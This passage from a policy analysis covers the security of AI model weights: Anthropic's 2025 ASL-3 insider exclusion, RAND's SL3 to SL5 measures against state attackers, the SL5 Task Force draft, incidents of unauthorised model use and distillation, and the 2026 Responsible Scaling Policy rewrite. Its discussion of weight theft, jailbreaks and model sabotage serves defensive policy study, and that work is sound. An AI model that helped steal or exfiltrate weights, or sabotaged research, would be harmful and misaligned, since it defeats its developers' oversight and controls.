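How much this changed depends on how many employees fall into the middle row. Anthropic gave no number and didn't explain what it means for a system to "process" weights. If the term includes every tool that lets a researcher do more than query the model, the exclusion could cover a large part of the technical staff.

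### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic called the amendment "a minor revision" and argued that neither threshold that required ASL-3 security justified protection against these insiders. At CBRN-3, it said, the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. A universal jailbreak (a way of phrasing requests that reliably gets past all the safeguards) was more likely than theft to cause this, and relatively few employees could steal the model. For the lower AI research threshold, Anthropic relied on its argument that the danger was sabotage by the model, not theft.

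The argument about weapons is based on the number of potential thieves, but the harm depends on how many people end up with a copy. One engineer who posts the weights online gives a model without safeguards to every novice with access to enough computing power, and Anthropic can't withdraw it. Anthropic may still be right that a jailbreak is a more likely route than theft. But if that makes theft by an engineer unimportant, it should make theft by a criminal group unimportant too, and Anthropic kept the requirement to stop criminal groups.

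The argument about AI research has a different gap. ASL-3 security had to be sufficient for every model between the lower and higher research thresholds, but a model well inside that range could speed up research considerably for a less careful company or a hostile state that obtained it.

### Did the bar move because Anthropic could not reach it?

Critics were at least as troubled by the timing. If Anthropic's security already met the old standard, the company had little reason to lower that standard a week before it took effect. They suspected that Anthropic had decided that the model needed ASL-3 security while its defences still fell short of the old standard. In that case, the company would have been violating its policy until May 14, unless it had approved interim measures.

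Lovely (2025), in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, had criticised the company for releasing Opus 4 without fully defining ASL-4, which it had promised in 2023 to do. In the comments, Lovely called the insider amendment a more significant retreat. An Anthropic spokesperson denied that the company could update the policy at any time, saying that the board had to approve changes. Board approval doesn't answer the complaint about timing, because the process included no period for public comment and Anthropic only had to publish a new version before it took effect.

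A company often understands a threat better as it gets closer, and may lower a requirement because it honestly concludes that it set it too high. It may also lower the requirement because it is running out of time to meet it, and an outsider would see the same change in both cases. If the company can make the change in the final week, critics also have no chance to object before the weaker requirement applies.

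The best evidence about what happened came nine months later from Karnofsky, who worked at the company. He wrote that staff had disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. Some believed it required preventing theft even by technical employees with authorised access to the weights, which he considered unrealistic "for the amount of time we ended up having". Others thought the standard had never covered those employees. Karnofsky thought Anthropic "probably" met this weaker version of the standard, even without the limits on outgoing data.

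These are one employee's personal views, in an essay that argues for looser commitments, but they support part of the critics' case. On the stricter reading, which better fits the wording before May 14, Anthropic would probably have needed interim measures or a pause. The amendment removed that problem and reduced the requirement to something Anthropic could probably have met without its most distinctive new control. None of this proves a breach, because Anthropic may have had adequate temporary protections, or may have made its decision about Opus 4 only after the amendment, eight days or less before the release.

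Critics also argued that the exclusion weakened protection against outsiders. Criminal groups often get into a company by taking over an employee's account, which gives them that employee's access. The two-person rule partly answers this objection. Unlike a dishonest engineer, a hijacker without the physical key can't complete a request for the weights. The protection is weaker if the hijacker waits until a real request has gone through and then uses the engineer's open session.

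The amendment also took away a simple test for employees. Engineers who worked with the weights could no longer treat their own ability to steal them as a sign that the company had missed its standard, because that was no longer a violation.

### What outsiders could check

Anthropic decided for itself that it had complied. Its Frontier Red Team reported on the model's abilities, a separate internal team criticised the report, and the company consulted outside experts on the final results. Amodei, the chief executive, and Kaplan, the Responsible Scaling Officer, then determined which standard applied and whether the company's security met it. Perrigo noted that breaking the policy carried no outside penalty except possible damage to the company's reputation.

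Some people beyond the two executives could see more than the public. Besides sending its reports to the board and the Trust, Anthropic promised summaries for ordinary staff, a lightly redacted version for a smaller group, and an anonymous channel for reporting violations. It also promised to tell a US government agency when a model needed more than ASL-2 protection. These measures make it harder to hide a serious failure, but they don't let the public confirm that the security works.

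Outside auditors reviewed the initial design of the ASL-3 controls and made what Anthropic called "important suggestions" for improving it. The company did not name these auditors or publish their findings in its report. It also listed four certifications, including SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001. These are useful evidence that a company runs an orderly security programme, but they are based on general business standards and don't certify that a criminal group would fail to steal a model. For audits, the ASL-3 standard itself required only that Anthropic "develop plans".

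The share of employees working on security was one of the few figures outsiders could compare. Anthropic had expected ASL-3 to require roughly 5–10% of its employees, and it reported 5.2%. That was down from about 8% a year earlier, when Anthropic had expected the share to grow. The two counts may use different definitions, and the number of security staff would still have risen if the company had grown by more than about 54%.

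Anthropic published less about its security than about its filters. Its separate report on whether the deployment safeguards were sufficient refers readers to the activation report for the security standard. The activation report lists measures for each security criterion but gives no test results, such as how far hired attackers got. Some secrecy is reasonable, since describing the remaining weaknesses in detail would help a thief. But an independent reviewer could see the details in confidence and publish only a verdict.

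Later releases added little on this point. In August 2025, Anthropic put Claude Opus 4.1 under ASL-3 as well, again as a precaution, according to its *Claude 4.1 System Card*. From February 2026, the company published Risk Reports covering all its models, including those it used only internally. Karnofsky wrote that month that the first report was under outside review, and that the only earlier experience with such reviews was a partial pilot covering one of four kinds of threat. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request these reviews and approve the reviewers. A review of current risks could give the public much more information about Anthropic's security in 2026, but would not necessarily establish whether the company met its old standard on May 13, 2025.

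## What protection against state attackers would take

The ASL-3 standard that Anthropic activated in May 2025 does not cover states that specifically target the company. A more dangerous model would need a stricter standard, and a security condition would require the company to stop training until it met that standard. A delay of months would be expensive, but if the defences take years to build, the condition works like a ban on training for any company that didn't start early.

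### How RAND chose its measures

RAND's 2024 report gives the best-known estimate of what these defences involve. Its 32 experts were six government specialists in information security, six people from the security industry, fourteen senior staff from frontier AI companies (eight of whom worked on security), four AI experts who used to work at such companies, and two specialists in insider threats.

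RAND kept an attack on its list of 38 if it found evidence that someone had carried out the attack or, for a new kind of attack, if most of the experts who commented thought it was likely. It also accepted a few because several experts said they knew of secret cases. Without those entries, the list would have missed some of what states can do, but outsiders can't check them.

Each feasibility score describes a single operation by the most capable attacker in its class against an average technology company with basic security. An operation counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if more steps remain. Many experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, so the published scores are RAND's judgement of the experts' central view.

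The experts largely agreed on what protection against amateurs and criminals would take, but disagreed about states. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state's highest-priority operation. RAND's lists for SL4 and SL5 are compromises between these views. If a company claimed to have reached SL5, qualified people would probably disagree about whether it had.

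### How a state could get in

Many of the attacks are familiar, such as stealing passwords, exploiting unpatched software, or finding a forgotten copy of the weights on a less secure machine. Some are cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

States can also use methods that few criminals can. They can stockpile zero-days, software flaws unknown to the maker, and use them against many targets. They can tamper with equipment before the company receives it, or reconstruct data from computers' electromagnetic signals. They can bribe or blackmail employees, or get their own people hired.

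RAND warns that adding up the cost of developing the tools for an attack overstates what the attack would cost a state, which has already paid for its tools and reuses them. The report notes that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and that a former FBI director implied China has more than 175,000 hackers.

A company can't make up for a weakness in one area by spending more in another. Excellent software security does little against an engineer who works for a foreign government, and careful vetting of engineers does little against a compromised network card.

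### What SL4 and SL5 require

RAND's SL3 measures restrict who can reach the weights and how. At SL4, the company physically separates the weights from the outside world and no longer relies on ordinary software to protect them. At SL5, it isolates them almost completely.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the weights | Central storage on dedicated devices | Separate setups with a few tightly defined connections | An isolated network, or special hardware that cannot output the weights |
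| Outgoing data | Limits on some interfaces | A hardware limit on all connections, for example 5% of the weights' size a year | At most 50 gigabytes a month from the isolated network, in any form |
| Physical access | Guarded or locked data centres | No one or two people can get in without further approval | Armed guards, and nobody works with the system alone |
| Independent layers of defence | 2 | 4 | 8 |
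| Security team | At least two dozen people or 5% of staff, whichever is larger | About 100 or more | As at SL4, with a dedicated team looking for unknown flaws |

The SL4 limit on outgoing data, 5% of the model's size a year, is far stricter than a limit that makes a theft take a few weeks. For a 2-terabyte model, it allows 100 gigabytes a year, so copying the whole model would take 20 years. A thief who first compressed the model to a quarter of its size would still need five years.

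But the limit also applies to the model's answers. A hundred gigabytes a year is about 3,200 bytes a second, or roughly 800 tokens a second at four bytes each. That might serve sixteen people at once at 50 tokens a second each. A company could set up many protected copies, each with its own allowance, but a thief who got into several could combine their allowances. This helps explain why RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to business.

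SL4 also includes confidential computing, in which a sealed part of the processor decrypts the weights and runs only code that auditors have approved. To protect the weights from a state, the processor has to withstand someone physically taking it apart, which the graphics chips of 2024 did not. Changes to the software that controls access to the weights have to wait at least 24 hours, so that an attacker who hijacks several accounts overnight can't approve a malicious change before anyone sees it. The company also tests the isolation by running a program next to the weights that keeps trying to copy itself out.

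Some SL4 measures affect the whole organisation. The security team can veto product decisions, and the company vets its investors in case one of them presses it to weaken security. RAND's experts disagreed most about measures like these, which reduce productivity or change how people work together. Some thought the number of people with access to the weights had to fall to the low tens, and others thought this unnecessary or impossible.

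RAND offers two ways to store weights at SL5. The first is a network with no outside connection, where several people must approve anything that leaves. The second is a device that holds the weights and answers requests but has no function for releasing them. Banks and certificate authorities protect cryptographic keys in a similar way. RAND knew of no such device for AI models in 2024. *AI Security Priorities*, a 2026 research agenda, still describes what such hardware "could" do, which suggests that the second option remains some way off.

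The first route suits training better than commercial use, because a model in training doesn't serve customers. RAND expected companies to train models inside an isolated network. Its most pessimistic judgement, that protection against the most capable attackers was "currently not feasible", concerned models that interact with the internet. A condition on training could therefore be easier to meet than one on release. This advantage shrinks if developers want models to use the live internet during training.

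### Why the work takes years

RAND thought companies could take most of its urgent steps within about a year. These steps included keeping fewer copies of the weights and giving fewer people access to them. It expected the critical measures against the most capable states to take much longer, and gave five years as an example. In 2024, it said achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

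RAND left out measures that needed novel research or might not work, so the five years are mostly for engineering and organisation, such as designing hardware, rebuilding data centres and finding trustworthy suppliers. Money can speed up some of this, but a chip company may take years to add a security feature, however much one customer wants it.

A company that waits for a positive test before starting a five-year programme has to stop training for five years, while one that starts three years before the test has to stop for two. Few companies would survive either halt while their rivals kept training. Anthropic faced this problem when it reconsidered its unilateral promise in February 2026.

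### Anthropic's sketch of ASL-4

Anthropic described a similar standard in 2023, in its early sketch of ASL-4. It wrote that stealing a model should be prohibitively costly for a state, "even with the help of a significant number of employees and the model itself". It suggested rooms built to the standards of the US intelligence community, software protection suitable for top-secret material, and external audits. It expected the work to require multiple years of advance planning.

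The sketched ASL-4 standard is much more than one step up from ASL-3. By May 2025, ASL-3 no longer required protection against even a single engineer with access to the weights. ASL-4 would require protection against a group of such engineers working for a foreign government, with help from a highly capable AI inside the company.

Anthropic estimates that ASL-3 security takes 5–10% of employees, and the lower end matches RAND's figure for SL3. The 2023 sketch gives no staffing estimate for ASL-4. A company with 2,000 employees that puts 5% of them on security already has the 100 people RAND suggests for SL4, so headcount is probably not the main obstacle. Finding people with the right skills may be harder, because RAND calls for at least ten with hands-on experience of state-level operations, in both attack and defence, and others who can discover important zero-days themselves.

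### A draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, aims to make SL5 available to AI companies by 2028 or 2029, so that a company could activate it within six months of deciding to. The group published its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), in March 2026. The draft concentrates on work that companies have to start years ahead, such as constructing buildings and ordering hardware. If companies did this work in time, a security condition at SL5 might halt their training for six months instead of several years.

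The draft assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 skilled people working for years with up to $1 billion. The company would do its research on a network with no outside connections, spread over offices and data centres that meet government rules for handling secrets. It would keep the weights in "Weight Enclaves" within this network, which run only tested and signed code. A physical limit on outgoing data would protect the weights even if the other defences failed.

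Each enclave has to fit in one facility. Anything too large for the data limit would have to travel to another enclave on encrypted drives. This is a serious problem for a company that trains one model across several sites, because the sites normally exchange updates constantly. Thiergart and colleagues concede that such training may prove infeasible. As a speculative alternative, they mention reinforcement learning in which the sites exchange updates once a day by drive. SL5 could therefore continue to slow training after the company had met the standard and the halt was over.

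The hardware isn't ready either. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, some protections still depend on the computer's main processor, and commercial chipmakers don't promise that their chips will withstand physical attacks. RAND found much the same gap in 2024.

The group also doesn't know whether private companies can vet their staff well enough. It proposes background investigations, continuous monitoring and requiring people to work in pairs in the most sensitive areas, but companies may need classified contracts or new laws to go further. It is equally unsure whether anyone can reliably detect malicious training data, or secure long-distance connections against a state. Security leaders from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the project, though the draft notes that contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it.

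In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo goes further and proposes a national effort to reach SL5. Nevo led the RAND report, so the proposal is hardly independent support for the report's conclusion that companies need the government's help. The task force, which included people from the companies, also left open whether companies could manage without that help.

### Where the developers stand

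Public estimates put the leading developers well below SL4. In a May 2025 talk, *Security*, Thiergart guessed that most were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that a few might be starting on parts of SL4. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a later commentary, puts frontier companies at roughly SL3.

On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3. *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the same rating.

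None of these estimates is backed by published evidence, and the latest relies on anonymous sources. They may also not be independent, because security specialists in this field talk to one another. But nobody in this group places a company securely at SL4, and the estimates fit what Anthropic has disclosed. RAND's SL3 covers insiders with access to the weights, but Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excludes them, so Anthropic could meet its own standard and still fall just below SL3.

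If the estimates are right, the companies moved up by at most about one level in the eighteen months to December 2026. SL4 and SL5 are much harder than the levels they have completed, so this pace gives little reason to expect them to reach SL5 by 2028 without a deliberate programme.

### What attackers have taken so far

Most documented incidents have not involved model weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a 2023 incident in which a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about the company's technology.

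In April 2026, an outside tip alerted Anthropic to a more worrying incident. A few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get an access key, then used it to run models without permission, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the route stayed open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview was exposed for about two of them, without filters to block dangerous biology. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. Nobody took any weights or got into the company's core networks.

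The contractors could use the model but not copy it, so the separation between the interface and the weights worked. But Anthropic's monitoring didn't catch the unauthorised use of a top model for weeks, even though the contractors were far less skilled than a foreign intelligence service.

Other groups have copied models' abilities by querying them. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Alibaba and four other Chinese firms of distillation, saying that they extracted billions of tokens from American models over millions of requests, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The firms hid behind resellers and proxy services to get around regional blocks. This shows how much effort well-funded rivals will put into obtaining the models' abilities, though distillation isn't theft of weights. Rivals have more reason to go after the weights of an unreleased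 model, because they can't query it.

None of these cases involves a state stealing the weights of a closed model. This is only weak evidence that no state has done so, because many of the national security experts RAND spoke to said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### Anthropic's moonshot projects

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) lists safety goals with target dates. In February 2026, it included a promise to start one to three "moonshot" security projects by April 1, because the world's best-resourced attackers might one day target the company. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records how the projects changed.

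The company chose two. The first was a small prototype of its research environment under extreme security, with isolated networks, limited remote connections and matching physical protection. It was meant to show how much such a system would reduce productivity. An inventory of the necessary parts, with a first analysis of costs and timelines, was due on May 15.

On May 5, Anthropic moved that deadline to September 30 so that staff could work on more ordinary improvements across the company. It added that early discussions had made it doubt that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, the same period in which it expected powerful AI might arrive.

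By October 19, Anthropic considered the project broadly complete. Staff had built the prototype, run real workloads in it, listed the controls they would need and begun putting some of them into normal use. The company also planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". But staff had not focused on physical security, which was part of the original goal. Anthropic also did not say how much the isolation reduced productivity, which would have been the most useful result for anyone deciding whether to make SL5 a condition of training.

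The second project checks that a model's answers come from a particular set of weights. This would reveal whether an attacker had secretly altered or replaced the model. A prototype now runs on Anthropic's live service and has caught one harmless glitch. It is useful against sabotage but does not stop anyone from copying the weights.

These steps strengthen security, but they are small compared with what SL5 requires, and Anthropic expects to need strong security soon. It thinks it plausible that as early as 2027 its systems could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers in fields including AI. Thiergart and colleagues designed SL5 mainly for this situation, and they are aiming for 2028 or 2029. If both dates are right, a company that made SL5 a condition of training such models would have to stop for at least a year.

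### When AI finds the flaws

The security levels describe attackers, and AI is making attackers more capable. RAND treated a large supply of zero-days as one of the main advantages states have over criminals. A criminal group that can use an AI model to search software for flaws gains some of that advantage without employing the people this work used to require. Nevo likewise expects AI to make less well-resourced attackers more capable.

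Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which covers misuse of its models from December 2025 to August 2026, argues that AI has a greater effect across the whole course of an attack than on finding flaws alone. Attackers can work faster and against more targets with fewer resources. A group that once had to choose between breaking into a company and searching its network thoroughly may now have time for both.

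If AI makes each layer of defence more likely to fail, a company needs more layers. Suppose each layer has a one in ten chance of failing against a criminal group, and the layers fail independently. Two layers, RAND's number for SL3, will both fail one time in a hundred. If AI raises each layer's chance of failure to three in ten, both will fail nine times in a hundred. To get the risk back below one in a hundred, the company needs four layers, RAND's number for SL4. The true probabilities are unknown, and a model that is good at finding flaws may find them in several layers at once, which would raise the risk further.

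The same company can therefore drop below SL3 without changing anything. A policy that lists fixed measures protects less each year as attackers improve, whereas one that names the attackers to stop becomes stricter, provided that the company reassesses its defences often enough.

Developers can also use AI for defense, since they have their best models before anyone else does and can use them to find and fix flaws in their own code. Anthropic considered a moonshot project that would use AI to find flaws, patch them automatically and detect unusual activity. Developers' head start may be short, because open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking by only a few months. Defenders also have to fix every important flaw, including those in other companies' products, because an attacker needs only enough of them to get through.

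In the long term, AI may help defenders more than attackers if it lets them remove software flaws faster than new code adds them. Until then, measures that don't depend on flawless software, such as physical isolation and cables that can carry only a little data, lose the least effectiveness, but they also take the longest to build. AI doesn't make engineers any harder to bribe, so companies still need vetting and supervision, which they find difficult to do alone.

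### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Signatories must specify which attackers their security should stop, including insiders, non-state outsiders, and any others the company expects, which could include states. They must also protect the model throughout its life, including during development. The code doesn't require SL4 or SL5.

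Signatories also agree to go ahead with developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Poor weight security could therefore stop training under the code only if the company concluded that the danger of theft made the overall risk unacceptable.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires a large developer's safety framework to describe how the company uses cybersecurity to prevent insiders or outsiders from altering or transferring unreleased weights without permission. The act sets no minimum level of security and doesn't make security a condition of training. A developer that writes such a condition into its framework is legally bound by it, which gives a cautious legal department a reason to leave it out.

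## Anthropic drops the unilateral commitment, February 2026

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and removed the rule that made further training conditional on weight security. Its leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would need protection against state attackers within two years. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. He did not think Anthropic should slow down that much on its own.

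### What happened to each security requirement

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic would like every developer, including itself, to follow the recommendations, but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| What a model can do | Anthropic's own plan for security | Recommendation for the industry |
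|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Significantly help expert-backed teams make new types, with damage far beyond COVID-19 | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses | Security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 |
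| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top research teams | "Moonshot" security projects, and logging of all critical AI development | Roughly SL4, plus controls on insiders up to the chief executive |

(A fourth threshold covers sabotage by a model that a company or government relies on heavily, where theft is not the main danger.)

Anthropic promises stronger security than it recommends for known weapons, since even ASL-2 had to stop opportunistic thieves, but weaker security than it recommends at the higher thresholds. A company that follows Anthropic's plan could train a model that automates AI research under security that a foreign intelligence agency can defeat.

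The recommended level of security also depends on politics, because Anthropic wants developers to defend against the strongest plausible attackers not bound by a credible safety regime. If the United States and China both joined such a regime, companies in each country would no longer need to protect their weights from the other country, so an agreement could reduce the security they have to build.

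The new policy has no equivalent of the old section 6.2, which stopped Anthropic from pretraining a comparable model while its security fell short and required it to delete weights it could not protect. Williams and Freund consider it unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to keep its promise on ASL-3. Anthropic also replaced its two AI research thresholds with a single one, set at the old upper level. A model that could do a junior researcher's job no longer needs ASL-3 security for that reason alone, although its knowledge of weapons would probably require it.

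Anthropic replaced the old conditions mainly with disclosure. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report on its models and the protections around them, and its Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals that are not "hard commitments". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report and decide whether development can go ahead. They need the explicit approval of the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if a major part of their case is that Anthropic adds little to the risk that other companies' models already pose.

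### The exceptions before 2026

Anthropic had always kept some ability to loosen its rules. In 2023, it could do so only in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, at a time when AI could help stop it. A rival's poor security alone would not have qualified.

A footnote in the October 2024 policy contained a much broader exception. Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed one of its capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little risk. It would have to publicly acknowledge the overall danger and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

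Williams and Freund conclude that every commitment in the 2024 policy was already conditional in principle. That is correct, but the condition required a rival to be careless first. Under version 3.0, Anthropic can be the first company to train a model that requires SL4 without having SL4, even if no rival has done anything wrong. The default has also changed from strong safeguards that Anthropic could weaken if others were careless to weaker ones that it strengthens if others do or if it has a clear lead.

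### The argument for giving up the promise

Anthropic's main argument is that a catastrophe could come from any developer's model, so the public's safety depends on the total risk from all developers' models. The old policy limited only the risk from Anthropic's own models. If Anthropic stopped and every other company carried on, the total risk might fall very little.

Anthropic also thinks one developer pausing alone could increase total risk. In its words, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that paused would fall behind and lose the ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

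Karnofsky also argued that if admitting a model has crossed a threshold means stopping for years, the people who assess the model are under pressure to find that it hasn't. He expected a company to assess risks more candidly if it could report a high risk without triggering a pause that its leaders considered a mistake.

He also thought that unreachable goals made for poor planning. The old policy had pushed Anthropic to build strong filters against misuse because that goal was difficult but achievable. Security against state attackers was not achievable in the time available, so it did not motivate staff in the same way. In his view, even the work on ASL-3 security had mixed results. He welcomed the resulting growth in security staff, but the work also concentrated their effort on the weights and on limits for outgoing data, when protection against a wider range of threats might have been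 worth more. An incident in April 2026 supports his point, since the contractors who ran Mythos Preview without permission used a stolen access key and never touched the weights.

### What the critics accepted and what they didn't

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more positively. In their view, Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and pause, keep it and later use the 2024 exception, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the third because using the exception would have rewarded Anthropic for arguing that its contribution to the risk was small, even if it wasn't.

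They still see a loss, because a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and might have led governments to act. A Risk Report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies going ahead would attract less attention. They also think Anthropic could have made more promises that don't depend on rivals, such as minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals. A staffing minimum would have been especially useful for security, where the reported share of employees had fallen.

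Williams and Freund argue that if the problem is one of collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) proposed federal rules that would require developers to publish a safety framework and a risk report at least every six months. It wrote that transparency alone is not sufficient for advanced AI. Publishing these documents would not be enough to solve the collective action problem with theft, because a company that fears losing ground if it secures its models before its rivals do needs a minimum standard that binds them too.

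In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz quotes Habryka as saying that the old policy was "obviously unworkable" and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. But Habryka also said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Some had told him that they were aiming for protection against state-backed hackers and were ready to pause if they couldn't achieve it. He therefore thought people should hold Anthropic to account for breaking a promise, even though he agreed with the decision.

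Mowshowitz largely agreed. He thanked Anthropic for announcing the change openly instead of quietly breaking the rule later, but expected the announcement to leave other companies less willing to make sacrifices for safety. He also thought that, without the threat of having to stop, Anthropic would invest too little in security precautions. He promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever made a significant sacrifice by pausing for an extended period. By April 2026, the betting market that Habryka had set up in 2023 on such a pause stood at about 0%.

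Kaplan denied that the company had made a U-turn and said that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". In replies that Mowshowitz reprints, Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supported the new policy, conceded that the 2023 text and many employees' statements had made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they turned out to be, and that this showed poor judgement. Thomas also recalled early discussion of something like version 3 in January 2025, well before Anthropic activated ASL-3 that May. Outsiders therefore relied for over a year on a rule that some people inside the company already wanted to replace.

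Karnofsky gave several answers to the critics:

- **On using a pause as an alarm.** He thought that in the political climate of early 2026, a lone pause would make Anthropic look deluded and help its competitors raise money and recruit. He argued that the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose a draw.
- **On setting a bad example.** He did not think that unilateral promises to pause were doing much good, so he saw little to preserve. Some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity, not as a reason to slow down themselves.
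- **On whether Anthropic would ever pause.** He could imagine circumstances in which a unilateral pause would be right, and had written some of them down privately. But he doubted that anyone could define them well enough in advance to make them binding.
- **On how easily Anthropic can rewrite its promises.** He had begun pushing for the new version in February 2025, and the effort took a year, so he did not accept that the company could revise its policy at any time.

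These answers are a reasonable case against binding Anthropic to the old rule. They are a weaker reply to Habryka, because a promise to pause is only useful to outsiders if the company keeps it even when it would rather not. Changing the policy took a year of internal work, but the people who slowed it down all worked for the company or sat on its governing bodies.

### When Anthropic would still wait

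In Appendix A of the new policy, Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, one that reaches the threshold for automated research.

One is a clear lead. If Anthropic has such a model, or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The argument has to follow the industry recommendations, which at this threshold include security of roughly SL4. This is still a demanding security condition on development, but it lapses if Anthropic no longer believes that its lead is significant.

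Suppose Anthropic is twelve months ahead, regards any lead above three months as significant, and needs three years to reach SL4. It would stop for about nine months and then continue without SL4. (The policy doesn't define a significant lead, so the three months are only an illustration.) A theft, which the delay is meant to prevent, could also end the delay early, because Anthropic would no longer be ahead if a competitor stole the model and could use it.

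In the other situation, every competitor that has or will soon have a highly capable model can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. Anthropic will then match or exceed their overall level of protection, and will delay until it does. Anthropic needs strong evidence about all of them, so a single careless or secretive company is enough to release it from this commitment. Because Anthropic compares overall protection, it could make up for weaker security with better monitoring or alignment.

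Neither promise covers a close race in which some competitors are careful and others aren't. Anthropic says pausing alone would do the most damage in that situation, so the gap is deliberate. The promises also don't cover a model that can help experts make new biological weapons but can't automate research, even though Anthropic recommends SL4 for such a model.

Anthropic also promises a "significant effort" to match any competitor that introduces a much better protection, if Anthropic could do so at a similar cost. If Google found an affordable way to reach SL4, for example, Anthropic would try to do the same but would not necessarily stop training in the meantime. Karnofsky called the promises about competitors a signal of intentions and thought their benefits and downsides were both fairly small.

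### Four revisions in four months

Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026. In version 3.1, on April 2, it added that it would "strongly consider pausing" development or deployment to improve safety even in cases that Appendix A doesn't cover. Anthropic said this had already been true. Version 3.0 could have been read as ruling out such pauses, and the addition makes clear that they remain possible. But it doesn't specify when Anthropic would pause, so nobody could show that Anthropic had failed to follow it.

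Version 3.2, on April 29, strengthened the Trust's role in outside reviews and entitled it to regular briefings. Version 3.3, on May 26, changed the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. A model now meets the threshold if it can replace the scarce human experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. The new wording lowers the required scale of harm from far beyond COVID-19 to comparable with it, but narrows the kind of help that counts. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz considers replacing experts a reasonable scenario to focus on but worries about ignoring every other route. The change affects security because this threshold is one of the two for which Anthropic recommends SL4.

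The threshold for automated research changed twice. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July 8, sets two alternative tests. The first is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is met if AI progress becomes twice as fast as both the expected rate and the fastest rate sustained without much help from AI, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

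As under the old AI R&D-5 threshold, doubling the speed of progress means fitting two years of progress into one, so ninefold yearly growth in effective compute would have to become 81-fold. The July revision clarified that Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if AI only made up for a slowdown. Suppose yearly growth would have fallen to threefold without AI's help but stays ninefold with it. Since 3 × 3 is 9, AI has doubled the speed of progress compared with what would otherwise have happened, but progress is no faster than before.

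Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is supposed to detect the start of runaway acceleration, and a steady pace may stay steady. This makes sense for detecting acceleration, but less sense for deciding how well to protect the weights. A model that would double the speed of a thief's research is worth stealing whether or not its owner's overall progress looks normal.

The revisions also bear on Karnofsky's argument about honesty. He had expected thresholds to be easier to apply once crossing them no longer meant a long pause, but Anthropic kept adjusting them. The adjustments may be honest attempts to define something difficult, and Anthropic said that this threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". But crossing it still activates Appendix A and can trigger a mandatory outside review, so Anthropic still has some incentive to define thresholds narrowly, though less than before.

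### Thresholds and security in the 2026 Risk Reports

On February 10, shortly before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling out this ability was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

The first Risk Report, later that month, rated the catastrophic risk from automated research as very low. METR reviewed the chapter on this risk with access to non-public material. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion and had significant problems with analytical rigour. Anthropic's judgement on the threshold that matters most for weight security therefore did not convince the outside experts who examined the evidence, although this doesn't mean that the risk was high.

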